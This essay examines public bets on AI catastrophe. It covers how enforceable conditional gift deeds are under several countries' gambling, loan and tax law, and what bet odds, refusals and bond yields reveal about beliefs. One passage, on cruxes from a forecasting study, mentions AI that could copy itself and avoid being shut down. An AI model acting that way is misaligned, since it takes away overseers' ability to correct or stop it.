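bruce thought that doubts about legal enforceability were holding such arrangements back, so he shared a template by Tyrone-Jay Barugh for a conditional gift deed, a formally signed promise to make a gift if a stated condition holds. His post links to the template instead of reproducing it, and says that his own agreement with Colbourn uses somewhat different wording.

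In common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, courts don't normally enforce a promise to make a gift. A promise is binding as a contract only if the other side gives something of value in return, which lawyers call consideration. If an uncle promises his niece $5,000 and then changes his mind, she usually can't sue him. The main exception is a promise made in a deed. LegalVision's *3 Mistakes to Avoid When Drafting NZ Deeds* explains that a deed needs no consideration.

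The formality of a deed takes the place of the payment. Someone who signs a document called a deed in front of a witness can't easily claim later that he was joking, and the document records exactly what he promised. *Deed* (Cameron, 2009) describes the traditional requirements in New Zealand, where the witness also had to add an address and occupation. The document didn't need a standard form, and if it was signed and witnessed, the most important test was what the parties intended.

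New Zealand has since changed some of the rules. Section 9 of its Property Law Act 2007, as reprinted in the government's online statute book (New Zealand Legislation, 2018), requires a deed to be in writing, executed and delivered. Executing a deed means signing it in the proper way, and delivering it means showing that it is now meant to take effect, usually by handing it over. Section 18 deals with specific performance of voluntary promises made by deed, which is a court order to do what one promised rather than pay compensation.

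### Where gambling law gets in the way

A deed removes the need for consideration, but it may not make a promise enforceable if the law treats it as an illegal bet. This is much less of a worry in Great Britain, where section 335 of the *Gambling Act 2005* provides that the "fact that a contract relates to gambling shall not prevent its enforcement." The Act also repealed older rules, some dating from 1710, that had stopped winners from suing. The change took effect on 1 September 2007 and doesn't cover earlier agreements. The Gambling Commission can cancel a bet that was substantially unfair, but only if a licensed betting business accepted or arranged it.

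If the lawyer in Colbourn's story objected to the bet on his house only because it was gambling, the objection shouldn't succeed in Great Britain. But section 335 leaves other grounds of illegality in place, so an objection based on mortgage law could still be right. A bet is also enforceable only if the parties meant to create a legal obligation. A court might well decide that MacAskill, Moll and the others didn't, because their terms call the growth bet an "honor commitment".

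New Zealand's *Gambling Act 2003* is stricter. It defines gambling as paying or staking something of value on an outcome that depends at least partly on chance, in the hope of winning money. A bet on human survival probably fits this definition, if a court accepts that the future of AI is partly a matter of chance. The Act allows private gambling only at a private residence, mainly as a social event, and with an equal chance of winning for everyone taking part. It also bans most remote gambling through a communication device, with exceptions that include some gambling run from abroad. Two New Zealanders who agreed a bet by email could therefore be breaking the law, and a contract relating to illegal gambling is an illegal contract.

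Colbourn has offered much the same bet to many people. Under the New Zealand Act, that could count as bookmaking if he did it as a business or to earn part of his living, but he has done neither.

A donation followed by the promise of a conditional gift may fall outside the definition of gambling, because neither step looks like a bet on its own. The $5,000 that bruce gave to PauseAI US was gone whatever happened to humanity. Colbourn then promised a gift on a condition, much as an uncle might promise his niece money if she graduates.

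But a court could easily read the two together. In the post, bruce discusses the "implied odds", compares them with those of an openly declared bet, and says some people might see the arrangement as a "de facto financing method". NickLaing, who wanted to make a similar deal, suggested calling it a "donation trade". That name wouldn't help bruce in court either, because each side in a trade gives something to get something.

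If bruce's donation was independent of Colbourn's promise, he gave nothing in return for it and needs a valid deed to enforce the promise. If he donated because Colbourn asked him to and promised to give more back, he probably did provide consideration, even though the money went to a charity. He might then be able to sue without a deed, but the arrangement looks more like a bet or a loan. Calling it a bet does little harm under British law, so two British bettors may be better off with a plain contract openly described as a bet.

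Australian law also recognises deeds, and institutions there use them for ordinary donations. In the University of Adelaide's *Deed of Gift* (2024), the donor signs before a witness, and there are separate signature blocks for individuals and companies. This ordinary use doesn't show that an Australian court would enforce a gift that depends on human survival. Gambling law also differs between Australian states, so a deed that works in one may not work in another.

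American states vary even more. New York makes private bets on uncertain events unlawful and the contracts void. In much of the United States, a sealed document once bound its signer even if nobody had given anything in return, but New York and California are among the states that have abolished that rule. Someone there who promises a future gift may be free to change his mind, unless the other person has relied on the promise to his detriment. bruce could argue that he did, if he donated because of Colbourn's promise, but he would again be linking the two gifts.

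### If a court calls it a loan

Once we link the two gifts, the arrangement resembles a loan of $5,000 at 21% a year above inflation. Some places cap interest rates or require lenders to have a licence, and a court there might refuse to enforce part or all of the debt.

The survival condition gives bruce some defence. In a bet on extinction the condition adds almost nothing because, as Jason points out, no lender can collect from an extinct species. But with a threshold of one billion people, Colbourn could be alive and rich in 2028 and still owe nothing, which is never true of an ordinary borrower. That makes the arrangement less like a loan, but also more like a bet.

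The label may affect tax too. If both gifts go to bruce himself, he ends up with $2,500 more than he donated, before inflation. A tax office could treat the extra money as a gift, gambling winnings or interest, and may tax each differently. Many countries also restrict tax relief on a donation if the donor gets something in return, so bruce might not get relief on the full $5,000.

Tax rules can also complicate the first payment. PauseAI is legally a Dutch foundation, so Grilo would have done better to send his €10,000 through a Dutch donor, who could have given it to PauseAI and paid less income tax, though this would have meant trusting one more person. He asked three organisations and two online groups for help but couldn't find a donor.

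A valid deed matters most if Colbourn dies before January 2028. His promise should then be a claim on his estate that his executors must deal with before they distribute the rest. Without a valid deed or contract, bruce would depend on the heirs' goodwill. Under Grilo's terms, Colbourn "or any of his heirs" will pay, but people who never signed an agreement don't normally owe a dead relative's debts from their own money. Executors who don't know about a debt due years later may also pay out the whole estate, so Colbourn should keep a copy of the deed with his will.

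### What a template can and cannot do

bruce didn't claim to have solved these problems. He warned that the template was no guarantee of enforceability, that he wasn't a lawyer, and that he had used the option most easily available to him, not the one most likely to stand up in court.

The template's clearest advantage is its lower cost. If a lawyer charges $1,000 to draft a deed, that is a fifth of bruce's donation. If twenty pairs of bettors share the same text, the cost is $50 per pair, though some will still need advice on their local law.

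In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a guide to contracts that might have to survive a transition to advanced AI, O'Keefe says that negotiating can also cause offence. A proud seller might resent a clause about what happens if he acts in bad faith, so the buyer doesn't ask for one. Grilo might have found it awkward to ask Colbourn what would happen if he broke his word. Neither side has to raise the subject if a standard form already includes the clause.

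Shared terms would also make prices easier to compare. Grilo and bruce used different survival tests, which may explain some of the difference in price. If several donors signed the same deed for different sums, readers could compare the yearly rates directly.

O'Keefe notes a tradeoff between using a legal tool in a novel way and knowing how courts will treat it. Sharing a new kind of document widely doesn't remove that uncertainty. Lawyers know what to expect from a deed that promises money to a university, but they can only guess how a judge would treat one conditional on most of humanity still being alive.

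A judge might also release Colbourn because the world had changed too much. O'Keefe describes legal doctrines that excuse people from a contract when circumstances change dramatically. In his example, someone signs a lease of several years on a neon sign, and then wartime restrictions on night lighting make the sign useless. Suppose AI wrecked the market for start-ups in 2027 and Colbourn lost nearly everything. He could argue that nobody had planned for this. He shouldn't win, since both men made the deal with upheaval from AI in mind, but a sentence in the deed saying so would make this clearer.

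The parties can say what happens if prices double, but they can hardly list everything that might replace money. O'Keefe recommends that they agree in advance to accept certain decisions made later, when people know more, within limits set at the start. An arbiter can make those decisions if the deed states its purpose, as the 2017 terms do for the inflation adjustment.

If Colbourn has no assets left in 2028, bruce will have a valid claim but won't be able to collect on it, however well the promise is worded. If Colbourn has the money but refuses to pay, bruce may have to sue in the country where Colbourn lives or owns property, which could cost more than $3,125.

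A deed also can't be enforced without working courts. If a disaster killed six billion people in 2027, about two billion would remain and the second gift would be due, but bruce might be unable to find a judge, a bank or Colbourn himself. The template is most useful if the world in 2028 is much like it is now, which is also what the optimist expects.

### Filling in a deed

1. Find out how the law treats private deeds, bets and loans where the pessimist lives and owns property. For a sum that would hurt to lose, pay a lawyer to check. If bets are enforceable there, consider a plain contract instead.
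2. Write in both full names and addresses. Name the person or charity that should receive the money if the optimist dies.
3. Record the first donation with its date, amount and recipient, and attach the receipt. Say truthfully whether the optimist made it in return for the promise.
4. Write each later gift as a formula. The first of Colbourn's could read "$3,125 multiplied by the US consumer price index for May 2026 and divided by the index for March 2025".
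5. Adapt the survival condition, source and arbiter from Ann and Ben's terms. Add that changes in the economy or in the pessimist's investments don't cancel the debt.
6. Say how much interest a late payment will earn and who will pay the legal costs of a default. If there is collateral, describe it and complete any registration that local law requires.
7. State that the document is a deed and binds the pessimist's estate. She should sign in front of an adult who has no interest in the outcome, have that witness sign too, and give the optimist the original.
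8. Publish the due dates. After each one, the optimist should post the receipt or say that no money came.

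## What a bet shows about the disagreement

Readers of a public bet usually want to know how likely each side thinks a catastrophe is. The odds are a poor guide to that, because bettors also consider what money will be worth to them in each outcome, and some bet for reasons that have little to do with the money.

### Same beliefs, different odds

Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of a dollar to someone depends on what happens in the world. Suppose Ruth and Ivan both see a 20% chance that AI will cause mass unemployment by 2030. Ruth is a translator who would lose her job, so a dollar would then be worth three times as much to her as otherwise. Ivan owns shares in AI companies and would be rich, so a dollar would be worth half as much to him. Each considers buying a ticket that pays $1 if mass unemployment comes.

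Let *p* be the probability of the event and *v* the value of a dollar if it happens, relative to its value if it doesn't. A buyer who pays *q* gains 1 − *q* with probability *p* and loses *q* with probability 1 − *p*. The highest price worth paying is

*q* = *pv*/(*pv* + 1 − *p*)

This comes to 43 cents for Ruth and 11 cents for Ivan. If he sells her the ticket for 25 cents, both gain, even though they agree completely about the future. Ruth is buying insurance. Anyone who read their prices as probabilities would wrongly conclude that she thought mass unemployment almost four times as likely as he did.

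The person who thinks the event is less likely can even end up betting on it. If Ivan's estimate were 50% and Ruth's were 25%, he should pay at most 33 cents for the ticket and she should pay up to 50, so she would buy it from him.

Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed the problem in 1988, in a paper that Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. One method they studied for learning an expert's probability is a promissory note, which pays out if the event happens, much like Ruth's ticket. The expert's price for the note equals his true probability if every dollar is worth the same to him in all circumstances. Otherwise, it comes close only when the payment is very small and he has no other stake in the event, and everyone has a stake in human extinction.

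Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, argues that no complete solution can rely on people's choices alone. In practice, an observer has to ask bettors what the money would be worth to them. Colbourn has partly answered this. He thinks a given sum does far more for PauseAI in 2024 than twice that sum in 2028. If he would otherwise have given PauseAI the repayment in 2028, he should accept Grilo's terms even if he were certain that humanity would survive. His willingness to repay double therefore doesn't directly measure his fear. It is still indirect evidence of that fear, because he would hardly value early campaigning so highly if he thought the danger was decades away.

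### Why the bettors bet

Yudkowsky explained his 2017 bet in the comments under Caplan's announcement. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against Donald Trump winning the presidency and one against the Go-playing program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol. He had been on the same side as the superforecasters both times. Caplan had won every bet he made. Yudkowsky joked that he should exploit this pattern by getting Caplan to bet that the world would survive.

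Yudkowsky stressed that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part", but added that people might draw conclusions from what he had chosen to ask for. When he imagined what he could gain from Caplan's winning streak, survival until 2030 seemed the most he could reasonably request. That remark is better evidence of his pessimism than the price, which was close to an ordinary interest rate. One reader, Kevin Dick, suspected that Yudkowsky was half joking and was buying cheap insurance in case Caplan's luck affected the outcome.

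Caplan's record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ted Sanders thought Caplan's real skill was finding people willing to make bad bets. Another reader pointed out that someone could bet ten Austrian-school economists that the dollar wouldn't collapse by 2030 and win all ten without deserving much credit.

Grilo's motive was to raise money for farm animals. He had given 78% of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think that animal welfare was a better cause. A bet with someone very worried about AI would increase what he could give, and Colbourn was the first person he thought of. Grilo expected the bet to add about $8,700 to his donations and to improve conditions for the equivalent of 71,500 chickens for a year. Another forum user also offered to take "the animal welfare side of this trade", for almost any amount above $1,000.

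A donor taking Grilo's side of the bet needs to believe that Colbourn will repay, but hardly needs an opinion about AI. Grilo puts the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year, but the same terms would have suited someone who put it at one in a hundred.

Colbourn wanted to draw attention to the danger. He wrote that the discussion would be a win if it made even one more person take the danger as seriously as he did. A commenter thought it slightly bad to make bets that lose money on average, present them as judgements about the facts, and hope the publicity makes up for the loss. The commenter gave a more extreme example, Balaji Srinivasan, who in 2023 conceded his bet that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days. Another commenter agreed that such bets make it harder to tell from people's bets what they actually believe.

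How much harder this is depends on how much Colbourn values the publicity. Suppose he values it at *B* euros, and values a euro equally in 2024 and 2028. He receives €10,000 up front and owes €20,000 if humanity survives, so he expects to gain if he puts the probability of extinction above (10,000 − *B*)/20,000. That threshold is 50% if the publicity is worth nothing to him, 30% if it is worth €4,000, and 10% if it is worth €8,000.

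Colbourn replied that he didn't expect to lose money, because he put the chance of never having to repay at 50% and hoped for returns on his investments. Without those returns, he would only break even at 50%, and if his true figure was 45%, he would lose about €1,000 on average. He can't answer the critics by pointing to the returns, because someone with no fear of AI could hope for them too.

The critics are right that his bet can't show whether his probability is 50% or 20%. It is still good evidence that he is sincere, since few people would risk €20,000 to publicise a danger they didn't believe in.

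### Would a real pessimist borrow?

Caplan draws conclusions from what pessimists don't do. He says that Yudkowsky has "legions of disciples" and that none of them had tried to make the same bet with Caplan in nine years. He overlooks Colbourn, who had approached him without success by 2024. Caplan also thinks that people who took their pessimism seriously would obviously borrow massively.

How much a pessimist should borrow depends on the interest rate. Suppose she would spend the same amount in the four years before her deadline as in the four years after it. At a real annual interest rate of *r*, she repays (1 + *r*)^4 dollars later for each dollar she borrows now, but only if she survives. So borrowing to spend more is worthwhile only if she puts the probability of extinction above 1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^4. That threshold is 18% at a real rate of 5%, and 34% at 11%.

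Above the threshold, she should still borrow only a limited amount, because she may survive and have to live on what is left. If she earns $50,000 a year, can borrow at 5%, gives extinction a 50% chance and values each period's spending by its logarithm, she should borrow about $43,000. That is a substantial loan, but other people might borrow as much for a new kitchen. She also has to find a lender, and a bank had already turned Colbourn down for a mortgage.

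Caplan's premise that beliefs about survival affect saving has good support. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reviews research on people who learn that they will live longer or die sooner than they thought. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy, and people then saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life considerably, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

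The closest comparison is with people who feared nuclear war. A commenter on Lermen's post passed on a rebuttal to Caplan and Cowen: were those people hypocrites if they didn't make extreme financial decisions? The economist Joel Slemrod studied a milder version of this question in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986). He reasoned that people expect a shorter future when the threat is greater, so they are less willing to put off spending.

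Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, tested this with telephone surveys of Americans in April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, even after the researchers allowed for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. Chow and colleagues misreport this result as a link between fear and higher saving. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* found the same pattern across twenty rich countries in 1981–4. A 10% increase in the share of people who thought a world war likely went with a private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. That effect is suspiciously large, and countries where more people expected war may have differed in other ways.

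These studies support Caplan on the direction of the effect but not on its size. As Russett and Slemrod note, 52% of Americans told pollsters at the end of 1983 that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least even. As a group, these people did not then run up huge debts to spend the money while they could. Many may have expected to survive a war, or given the pollster a number they had hardly thought about. But the episode shows that people can report a serious fear and change their finances only modestly.

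One reply to Chow and colleagues' original post offers a reason taken from card games. A player who is losing should assume that the cards still allow her to win, because otherwise her choices make no difference. A pessimist who thinks this way plans for the futures in which humanity survives, and in those futures she will have to repay her debts.

### Declining a $10,000 offer

Grilo drew a similar inference from the lack of takers for his even-money bet on superintelligence by the end of 2028. He thought the more likely explanation was that people "do not actually believe in short AI timelines". A commenter called Vojta objected that the terms were bad even for someone who believed in short timelines. Many people who expect superintelligence soon also expect it to go badly, so they would win the bet when the winnings were least likely to reach them or be useful.

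Grilo's answer was to choose a later date. Suppose the bettor has a 60% chance of winning and an 80% chance of being paid if she wins, but is certain to pay if she loses. Her expected profit is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4, or 8% of the stake. In general, if she can expect to receive and use a fraction *u* of her winnings, she breaks even when her probability of winning is 1/(1 + *u*). That is 56% when *u* is 0.8 and 91% when *u* is 0.1. Grilo accepted that no date would suit someone pessimistic enough.

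Vojta made a counteroffer in which Grilo would pay him $10,000 at once and get it back in January 2029, with something extra, if Vojta was alive and the question hadn't resolved. Vojta wouldn't pay an extra $10,000, but would start to consider about $5,000. Over four years, those sums amount to annual interest of about 19% and 11%. The counteroffer shows roughly where Vojta's limit lies, which a plain refusal would not have done.

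Others doubted that the bet was a good use of money. One asked Grilo who would think that betting him $10,000 would help AI go better than donating it. Grilo replied that a winner could donate the profits, and that funders should spread their spending over time so that a dollar does as much good in one year as in any other. OscarD, another commenter, suspected that the largest AI safety funder lacked the staff to spend this way, which would make other people's donations more valuable now than in 2029.

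Some people decline to bet because they dislike the subject. Mark Bahner, a reader of Caplan's 2017 post, wrote that he probably wouldn't bet on doom even after AI had killed its first million people. He said that doing so would be too depressing and would mean admitting that his forecasts of long lives and great wealth in 2100 were wrong.

A refusal is weak evidence that someone is insincere, because people have so many other reasons to refuse. Suppose 95% of people who really expect superintelligence by 2028 would turn Grilo down, as would 99% of people who only claim to expect it. An observer who initially gave someone a 50% chance of being sincere should lower that to only 49% after a refusal, but raise it to 83% after an acceptance. Refusals would become informative if Grilo found terms that most sincere believers would accept, but the limited response to Barnett and Besiroglu's 2022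 offer suggests that such terms are hard to find.

### What interest rates show

The bond market draws on the views of far more people than any private wager. The argument of Chow and colleagues starts from a standard equation for the real interest rate:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *g* is the growth rate of people's spending, and *σ* measures how willing they are to move spending from one year to another. *ρ* is the rate at which they discount the future, which includes the chance that they won't live to see it. If *ρ* is 1%, *σ* is 1 and *g* is 1%, the real rate is 2%. Adding an extinction risk of 5% a year would raise it to about 7%.

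Real rates on 30- to 50-year debt were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument, so they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the markets were badly wrong. They later compared changes in ten-year real rates with changes in professional growth forecasts, using data from up to 89 countries. When growth forecasts rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, but the forecasts never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in rates.

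Even if interest rates perfectly reflected investors' expectations, they wouldn't settle the argument between optimists and pessimists. Expecting either a boom or extinction pushes rates up, so high rates would mean that investors expected one or the other without showing which. Share prices, on which Cowen wants pessimists to bet, are even harder to interpret. In the same paper, Chow and colleagues point out that extinction would make shares worthless, while a boom could raise profits but also raise the interest rate at which investors discount them.

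More recent evidence makes the bond market more puzzling. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined American government bonds around 30 major model releases by four AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025. If investors reacted as the equation suggests, long-term yields, the yearly returns on these bonds, should rise on news of faster progress. Instead, they fell and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about the pace of AI, according to a crowdsourced forecast. An earlier version of the paper, covering 2023 and 2024, found the same for corporate bonds.

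Read literally, the equation would imply that better AI led investors to expect less growth or less danger. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) discusses this puzzle.

One possible explanation concerns the government's finances. According to *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would raise the fundamental value of American government debt by $1.3 trillion. If investors fully allowed for this, yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points because the government would be a safer borrower, whatever investors believed about extinction.

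Uncertainty about growth could also keep the real rate low, because people save in case they end up among the losers. Chow and colleagues account for this by subtracting a further term from the rate, equal to half the variance of growth if *σ* is 1. If people expect 10% growth with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the real rate is 1% + 10% − 8%, or only 3%.

The economist Caleb Maresca (2025) found that expectations of transformative AI could push up interest rates well before any breakthrough. But Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a later paper of his in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the rate on safe debt falls to nearly zero. He advises caution in using long-term bond yields to judge what markets expect from AI.

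Low interest rates are therefore weak evidence against a coming boom. They are somewhat better evidence that investors don't expect extinction, because a higher risk of death raises the rate in every model Chow and colleagues consider. But bond prices mostly reflect the views of people with a lot of money to lend. A pessimist who thinks these lenders are wrong can profit by borrowing to spend early, up to her credit limit, or by betting that yields will rise while she is still alive, but neither would move the market much.

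### Eight weeks of argument

If prices can't show why people disagree, researchers can ask them directly what would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, all specialists, and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

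Neither group changed its view much. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Six of the worried group lowered their estimates, but three of those credited the attention AI began to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4, rather than anything the sceptics had said. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

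Caplan's test applies only to people like Colbourn, who see a large risk within a few years. The worried group's 20%, spread evenly over 77 years, is about 0.3% a year, far too little to justify borrowing at any ordinary interest rate.

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

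This is an average over both possible answers, and one answer can change a person's estimate much more than the other. The researchers describe a sceptic who starts at 1% and gives some alarming event a 20% chance. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate drops to 0.4%. If it does, her estimate more than triples to 3.4%, which is still far below 20%.

That makes it less likely that a short-dated bet will settle the argument. The near-term economic effects of AI, which decide Grilo's bet with Manheim, didn't seem to be strong cruxes, and neither did progress in many AI abilities. The two groups gave almost the same median probability, 88% and 90%, that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and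 the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years.

A good crux can also make a bad bet. If two people both give METR's finding a 20% chance, neither can expect to profit from betting on it, even if it would change both their minds. They could still write down in advance how much each possible result would change their views, without staking any money, and observers would learn more from that than from a wager on growth.

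The study was small, and the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, so its 5% may not hold for other pairs. It also found that whether their own peers would change their minds was a highly informative question for both groups. This gives public bets a use that doesn't depend on the price. If a respected pessimist conceded in 2030 and explained why, other pessimists might take more notice of that than of the event that decided the bet.

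### Reading a published bet

1. Take the interest out of the price. For a prepaid bet, this leaves the largest chance of non-repayment that the optimist could accept, which at 5% a year is 6% for Caplan's 2017 bet and 40% for his 2026 bet. It is a limit, not an estimate by either side.
2. Allow for default. If Caplan thought that Colbourn had a 30% chance of defaulting even if humanity survived, the 40% shrinks to a 14% chance of catastrophe. If he would have left the money in savings until 2030 anyway, even the 14% has no bearing on his beliefs about extinction.
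3. Look for the motive, in the comments as well as the announcement. Ask whether each person would still have bet if nobody else had known about it, and what else they hoped to gain. For bets that pay in donations, find out when each side thinks a donation does most good.
4. Compare the stake with the bettor's wealth. The $500 that Colbourn owes Caplan is 0.1% of the least he expected to be worth in 2027, and the €20,000 he owes Grilo is about 4%. Then check the edge, since a large stake at odds the bettor considers fair is still weak evidence of conviction.
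5. Find out who else had the offer. If a hundred people saw it and one accepted, the taker probably has unusual beliefs, unusual finances or an unusual liking for bets, and the terms aren't a market price. Look for counteroffers from the other ninety-nine before deciding that they didn't mean what they said.
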